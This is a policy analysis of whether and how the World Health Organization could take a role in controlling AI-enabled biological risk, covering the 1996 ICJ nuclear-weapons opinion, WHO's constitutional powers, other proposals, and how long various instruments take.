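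WHO already manages a similar conflict with medicines. It encourages countries to use vaccines and drugs, while a separate department checks the quality of products that manufacturers submit. Manufacturers accept the checks because approval helps them sell to UN agencies. WHO could offer AI companies a comparable incentive only where health systems buy their products, so it would have little influence over models that developers don't sell to health systems. Separating the staff who promote AI from those who assess its risks would reduce the conflict, but the recent job cuts would make this harder.

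The risk to data sharing is the most serious objection to giving WHO investigative duties. Losing the cooperation of health ministries could delay the detection of natural outbreaks, which are far more common than deliberate ones. The best reply is that WHO would face this problem even if it stayed out of AI, because it already has to help when an outbreak may be deliberate. It can limit the damage by leaving blame to others, as it does when it supports investigations by the UN Secretary-General. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep WHO from tracing users of AI models, but not to stop it advising governments on safeguards.

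### WHO's biosecurity record as the better qualification

WHO's *Call for Experts* (2025), which sought new members for its health-security group, cites the IHR and Assembly resolutions from 2002 and 2021 as the basis for WHO's part in the public health response to the deliberate use of biological and chemical agents. It does not rely on WHO's AI work. On this view, WHO's biosecurity record qualifies it for a role in AI-enabled biological risk, and its publications on AI in hospitals are mostly irrelevant.

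If WHO had never written about AI in health, it could still coordinate the response to an outbreak, help governments negotiate access to pathogen data and advise on which DNA sequences are dangerous. It would still be unable to test AI models. It would lack some contacts with people who work on digital health, and perhaps the chance to put safeguards into the advice that ministries use when they buy AI tools. Those are useful, but they are a small part of controlling AI-enabled biological risk.

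The best objection is that WHO's biosecurity experts may not know enough about AI either. The expertise listed for WHO's *Health-Security Interface Technical Advisory Group* includes biosafety, public health intelligence and relations with the military, but not AI. WHO's main biosecurity texts also contain little about AI companies that never handle a pathogen. On their own, these experts might write sound rules for laboratories but fail to cover chatbots. WHO would therefore need new AI expertise whichever part of its work it built on. People who test models would be more useful than more ethicists, although ethicists could help decide which restrictions are fair to doctors and patients.

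The biosecurity side is not well funded either. According to PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026), Tedros named emergency preparedness as one of the "pockets of poverty" in WHO's budget. Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts* reported a $553 million funding gap in WHO's emergency operations. A new programme on AI could take staff away from outbreak detection, which helps against every kind of epidemic. A small grant to WHO for work on AI and biological risk would probably achieve more by paying for a few model testers to work with the dual-use group than by having the AI ethics group take on the subject alone.

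## The legal basis for a WHO role, and the forms it could take

WHO's record on outbreaks may qualify it for a role in AI-enabled biological risk, but it can act only where its constitution gives it authority. No court has ruled on how far that authority extends to AI. The closest precedent is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), in which the International Court of Justice considered how far WHO may involve itself with a weapon that would do enormous harm to health.

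### The 1996 opinion

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether, given the health and environmental effects of nuclear weapons, a state that used them in war would breach its obligations under international law, including WHO's constitution. Weeramantry (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, recounts that Vanuatu, one of the sponsors, blamed nuclear activity in the Pacific for cancers and birth defects among its people. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom objected that the subject was outside WHO's competence or too political for it. WHO's own legal counsel advised that the lawfulness of nuclear weapons was not within its normal mandate. The Assembly sent the question anyway, by 73 votes to 40 in a secret ballot.

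On 8 July 1996 the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. A UN agency may ask for an opinion only if the General Assembly has authorised it to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found that WHO's request met the first two conditions but not the third.

The judges first considered WHO's functions, which its constitution lists under 22 headings. They accepted that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect people. But they found that none of its functions depends on whether the cause of an injury is lawful. A burned patient needs the same treatment whether or not the weapon was legal, so WHO could do its work without a ruling on legality.

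The Assembly had also argued that medicine could do very little after a nuclear attack, so the only option was primary prevention, meaning action to stop the harm from happening. The International Court of Justice answered that WHO may take only preventive steps that fall within its listed functions. It noted that WHO's 1987 report on nuclear war had declined to outline the political steps needed to prevent one. The report said WHO could help by spreading information about the health consequences.

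The Court based this on the "principle of speciality". A state can act on any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it for a particular purpose. It may also have implied powers that are essential to its duties but not mentioned in its constitution. The Court held that judging the legality of a weapon was not essential to WHO's duties. It also pointed to the division of work in the UN system, where the UN itself deals with the use of force, disarmament and the regulation of armaments. It reasoned that the idea of a specialised agency would mean very little if an agency could rule on any weapon that affected its work.

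The Assembly's vote did not change this, because a majority can follow all the voting rules and still adopt a resolution on something outside WHO's powers. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but any government opposing a new WHO role would probably cite this one.

### The judges who disagreed

The three dissenting judges gave different reasons. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Opinion dissidente de M. Shahabuddeen*, argued that the Court had misread the question. In his view WHO was asking only whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break WHO's constitution, not whether the weapons were unlawful in general. An organisation can reasonably ask whether a member has broken the organisation's founding treaty, especially if the member's conduct makes its work harder. Shigeru Oda, who agreed with the Court's refusal, thought it should have paid more attention to this part of the question.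 But he complained that delegates had never really agreed on the request, according to the United Nations' summary of the case, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996).

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) argues that the Court applied the principle of speciality too narrowly to health. Several UN bodies would have to work together after a nuclear attack, and he did not accept that this would encroach on anyone's powers. He wrote that such a narrow view could mean even the Security Council was encroaching when it dealt with health and humanitarian affairs.

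As examples of shared work, Weeramantry cited drug patents, which concern both WHO and WIPO, and nuclear waste, which concerns both WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also argued that prevention is as much a part of public health as treatment. Planning for it depends on the law, he argued, since WHO would prepare differently for a cancer-causing drug that anyone could buy than for a banned one.

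The argument about planning seems weak for nuclear weapons, because WHO would have to prepare for an attack whether or not it was legal, but it is stronger for AI. If a country lets developers publish the weights of a model that gives dangerous help, many more people can use it, and health agencies have more to prepare for. WHO would therefore have a reason to study the rules on AI models, though this would not give it the power to change them.

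*Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, a later article by a Cambridge lecturer in international law, also faults the Court for not focusing on material factors when it turned down WHO's request.

### What the opinion means for AI

Two cases are fairly clear. WHO can prepare for and respond to an outbreak that someone used AI to cause, because its competence does not depend on how an outbreak started. It cannot rule that a government broke the Biological Weapons Convention by using AI to design a pathogen, since that would mean judging whether a weapon is legal.

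AI models themselves are harder to classify. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, and most people use it for ordinary purposes, so a rule on testing it is hard to describe as disarmament. But an opponent could cite the International Court of Justice's wording on prevention, which allowed measures to protect people "in the event of such weapons being used or such activities engaged in". This may mean preparing for the consequences of a hazardous activity, not stopping it. On that reading, WHO could help countries stockpile vaccines but could not advise a developer to withhold a model.

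That reading is probably too narrow, because WHO works to prevent disease as well as respond to it. Governments negotiated the tobacco convention through WHO to reduce smoking, and WHO inspects the laboratories that hold smallpox.

The International Court of Justice treats an organisation's practice as evidence of its powers. When it considered nuclear weapons, it found that WHO had reported on their health effects but not on their legality. It was not persuaded by isolated passages in World Health Assembly resolutions, including one from 1969 on chemical and bacteriological weapons. WHO's record on dangerous pathogens is much longer and more consistent. Its ethics guidance on AI adds little to that record, because experts wrote it, governments did not vote on it, and it does not cover biological misuse. The 2026 resolution on teleradiology is better evidence that governments want WHO to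 work on AI, but only in clinical care.

WHO could claim an implied power only if that power is essential to its duties. Receiving information about a dangerous incident might qualify, since WHO cannot warn countries about a threat it does not know about. Testing AI models would be harder to justify as an implied power while developers and national institutes already do it.

The dissenting judges would probably have allowed WHO more freedom. Weeramantry imagined a country that had armed its rockets with a virus such as Ebola before any treaty banned this. He found it inconceivable that anyone would have called it an abuse for WHO to ask the Court whether using such weapons was legal. But even he accepted that WHO could not write the rules on the use of nuclear weapons.

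In the 1996 case, only nine of WHO's 189 members told the Court that WHO had no competence to ask its question, but four of the nine had nuclear weapons. A similar split could arise over AI, with most governments wanting WHO to act and the few whose companies build the most capable models objecting. An Assembly vote would neither settle whether WHO had the legal power to act nor give it access to the models.

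### What WHO's constitution allows

Some powers belong to the Assembly, while WHO's staff can carry out many of the listed functions within the budget. The table shows which tasks in controlling AI-enabled biological risk each article could support.

| Article | What it allows | Who must agree | Tasks it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Advice, research, coordination, technical assistance and emergency aid | Usually WHO's staff, within the budget; aid needs the government's request or consent | Assessing the threat; advising on models and data; responding to outbreaks |
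| 23 | Recommendations on anything within WHO's competence | A majority of governments voting in the Assembly | Non-binding standards for testing, release, data and DNA screening |
| 21 | Regulations on five listed subjects | A majority in the Assembly; governments can then opt out | Reporting outbreaks; possibly standards for synthetic DNA |
| 19 | Treaties on anything within WHO's competence | Two-thirds of votes, then each government that joins | Duties on governments to make developers test models or report incidents |

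Article 2 also lets WHO take "all necessary action" to achieve its objective, which is the highest possible level of health for everyone. Despite its broad wording, this clause is a weak basis for a new power. The Assembly relied on it in 1993 when it put a question to the International Court of Justice, and the Court still found too little connection between the question and WHO's functions.

Article 21 is the most attractive power because its regulations bind governments that do not opt out, but it covers only a few subjects. These are procedures to prevent the international spread of disease; the names of diseases and causes of death; standards for diagnostic procedures; and the safety, purity, potency, advertising and labelling of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade. The Assembly has used this power only for the IHR and for rules on naming diseases.

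A rule on testing chatbots does not fit any of the subjects listed in Article 21 well. The best argument would be that testing is a procedure to prevent the spread of disease, but the link from a model's answers to an outbreak is long and uncertain. Synthetic DNA fits somewhat better, because companies sell it across borders and it is arguably a biological product, though the governments that wrote the list probably had vaccines in mind. AI in health care fits best. Software that reads X-rays carries out a diagnostic procedure, so the Assembly could perhaps set binding standards for its accuracy.

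Treaties can cover more subjects, but only governments join them, so a company would have new duties only after its government had joined and passed a law. Member States could also amend WHO's constitution to give it a clear role in AI. This would take a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and acceptance by two-thirds of Member States, which seems unlikely when they haven't yet asked WHO for advice on the subject.

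### What others have proposed

Most proposals on AI and biology give the work to bodies other than WHO. The most detailed is *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) by INHR, a policy group with an office in Geneva. It grew out of a dialogue on military AI safety between American, Chinese and other experts. Fourteen organisations, including INHR, endorsed its 20 recommendations, which call on governments to require safety tests for the most dangerous capabilities, build their own testing teams, screen DNA orders, and consider limiting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

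INHR proposes that countries cooperate through expert support for the BWC, a technical contact point in each government and regular sharing of information about threats. It does not ask for a WHO role, and mentions WHO only in the glossary, as the source of the definitions of biosafety and biosecurity. INHR extends both definitions to AI, so that biosecurity also covers protecting model weights and AI tools that could help someone cause harm.

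The Global Health Security Agenda group also preferred a separate forum. NTI's statement calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together and does not name WHO.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that governments should agree in advance which warning signs should trigger which actions. He criticises the voluntary accord that leading AI companies had signed at the White House days earlier, because it leaves them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

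Panjabi is watching for three signs and proposes a response to each. If a novice uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert, independent evaluators should test models before release. If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, biological design tools need watermarks and tracing. If AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA suppliers and automated laboratories should screen more of their customers' work. None of these actions falls to WHO. He also reports that Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council, where the 1996 opinion would send such a request, to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

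The clearest request for a new WHO role is the demand that researchers report dangerous pathogen experiments to WHO, made in the February 2026 letter that IT for Change published. Even this reporting requirement would not give WHO authority over AI models.

The lack of such a proposal doesn't show that WHO would do the work badly. NTI runs its own forum, so it has less reason to look to WHO. But a government that wanted WHO to oversee AI models would have to write most of the proposal itself.

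### Possible roles, from light to heavy

The simplest step would be to add deliberate misuse to the 2024 guidance on LMMs. WHO's staff could do this with the existing expert group and a few biosecurity specialists, without a vote by governments. The writers would need only published information, such as how developers test for dangerous capabilities and which findings lead them to delay a release. They could advise developers to include people with laboratory experience in red teams, and advise governments to wait for test results before requiring wide access to a publicly funded model. Panjabi's method would make the advice more useful, since a regulator could look up which finding should lead to which action. Developers might ignore the advice, and ministries might put too much trust in a developer's claim to follow it.

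WHO could also extend the 2022 life-sciences framework to biological AI models and their training data. This would need the dual-use advisory group and a donor, and perhaps an Assembly resolution to give it more weight. WHO could write a checklist for developers of these models. INHR has already suggested one item, that developers assess biosecurity risks before they start building.

It would be difficult for WHO to publish guidance on which data add most to the danger, because a detailed list would also help an attacker. Records that link particular mutations to how easily a virus spreads are obvious candidates. WHO could publish the principles and give the details only to governments. The extension would still fail if university researchers posted models online without consulting anyone. Strict limits on the data could also cut off scientists in the countries that supplied them.

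Both documents would quickly become outdated, which is a reason to set up a standing group of biologists and people who test AI models. The Director-General could create it without an Assembly vote. The group could start from published research, but to say much about the newest models it would need confidential briefings from developers or national institutes, which might refuse to give them.

The group's most useful job might be to agree on warning signs. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise and did not alert the president. A WHO group could, for example, decide in advance what health agencies should do if novices with a language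 model clearly outperformed novices without one in a laboratory trial. The group might duplicate the scientific advisory mechanism that governments are discussing for the BWC. To stay within the 1996 opinion, it would also have to leave others to judge whether a country's research is a weapons programme.

Receiving reports of dangerous findings or incidents would be a much bigger step, because WHO would have to keep secrets. For a voluntary system, WHO and participating developers would have to agree on what to share. A compulsory system would need new IHR provisions or a treaty, followed by national laws, since the IHR bind governments, not companies.

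A recent case shows what WHO might do with a report of AI misuse. According to Panjabi, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had misused its models for biology, and banned the accounts. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. If WHO had received a report of that case, its flu experts could have judged how worrying the questions were without knowing the researcher's name, and WHO could have asked the government concerned about unusual infections nearby. The developer could therefore send the scientific content to WHO and the user's identity to the police, which would keep WHO out of criminal investigations. The national contact points that INHR proposes could connect WHO and the police.

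Such a system could easily fail. Companies might report very little for fear of lawsuits, or so much that WHO's staff could not read it all. A leak could reveal dangerous details or ruin an innocent scientist. American developers might also need US government approval to share sensitive material with WHO, which the US says it has left.

Testing models would be the hardest role for WHO because it lacks the necessary specialists and access to developers' models. Compulsory testing would require a treaty and then national laws. The results could arrive after a company had released the model, and a leak of the test questions would make the test useless. The worst outcome would be wrongly declaring a model safe, because the ministries most likely to rely on WHO are those that can't check its results.

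WHO could instead support organisations that already do this work. It could help national AI institutes design trials and choose tasks that matter for public health, and explain their published results to countries without an institute. WHO's constitution already lets it give technical assistance when a government asks, so it would need no new authority. This support would achieve little if the institutes kept their important results secret.

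WHO could also brief governments in the BWC on how an AI-designed pathogen might spread and how quickly health systems could respond. Governments would have to agree to any formal role by consensus, so any one of them could block it. If the talks collapsed, WHO would have no forum for its advice. But there is a good precedent for WHO advising on health while governments negotiate. Weeramantry points out that in 1970 the Assembly called for the rapid prohibition of biological weapons as a necessary measure for human health. Governments then wrote the ban in disarmament talks and opened the BWC for signature in 1972.

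### How long each instrument takes

WHO has recently produced advice much faster than binding rules. The start dates for the two guidance documents are approximate because neither began with a World Health Assembly decision. For the guidance on large multi-modal models (LMMs), the earliest reasonable start date is the launch of ChatGPT.

| Instrument | Start | Publication or adoption | In force | Time taken |
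|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 LMM guidance | After November 2022 | January 2024 | Non-binding | Less than 14 months |
| 2022 life-sciences framework | 2020 | September 2022 | Non-binding | About two years |
| IHR amendments | May 2022 | June 2024 | September 2025, for most parties | 24 months to adoption, 40 to entry into force |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | 41 months to adoption |

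Governments hope to agree on the Pandemic Agreement's annex in May 2027, almost five and a half years after they started work on the text. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications.

AI changes much faster than this. Governments started work on the IHR amendments six months before ChatGPT launched. By 2025, when the amendments took effect, the leading developers were strengthening their safeguards against biological misuse. A year later, newer models no longer made several of the mistakes seen in the 2025 laboratory trial.

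NTI predicted in a March 2026 review of AI and biology that the next 18 months would probably be pivotal in determining whether voluntary safeguards, tests and international coordination caught up with the technology. The review's next edition described steady, incremental progress, including better protein-design tools and coding agents that make computational biology easier. Progress in biological AI may therefore be less dramatic than in chatbots, but it is still fast compared with treaty-making.

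The Assembly next meets in May 2027. If it asked for binding rules then, and governments worked as fast as they did on the IHR, the rules would take effect in about September 2030, three years after NTI's 18 months end. Asking the International Court of Justice to clarify WHO's powers first could add years. The Court took almost three years to consider the question about nuclear weapons, and then declined to answer it. If WHO began new guidance in January 2027 and wrote it as quickly as the LMM guidance, it could appear in early 2028. A short supplement might take less time, since the expert group for the LMM guidance met for only about four months.

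Slow legal instruments can still be useful if their wording is general enough. The IHR, for example, already cover outbreaks caused using AI. A new regulation or treaty could oblige governments to report serious biological misuse of AI and leave the technical thresholds to an expert group that could revise them every few months.
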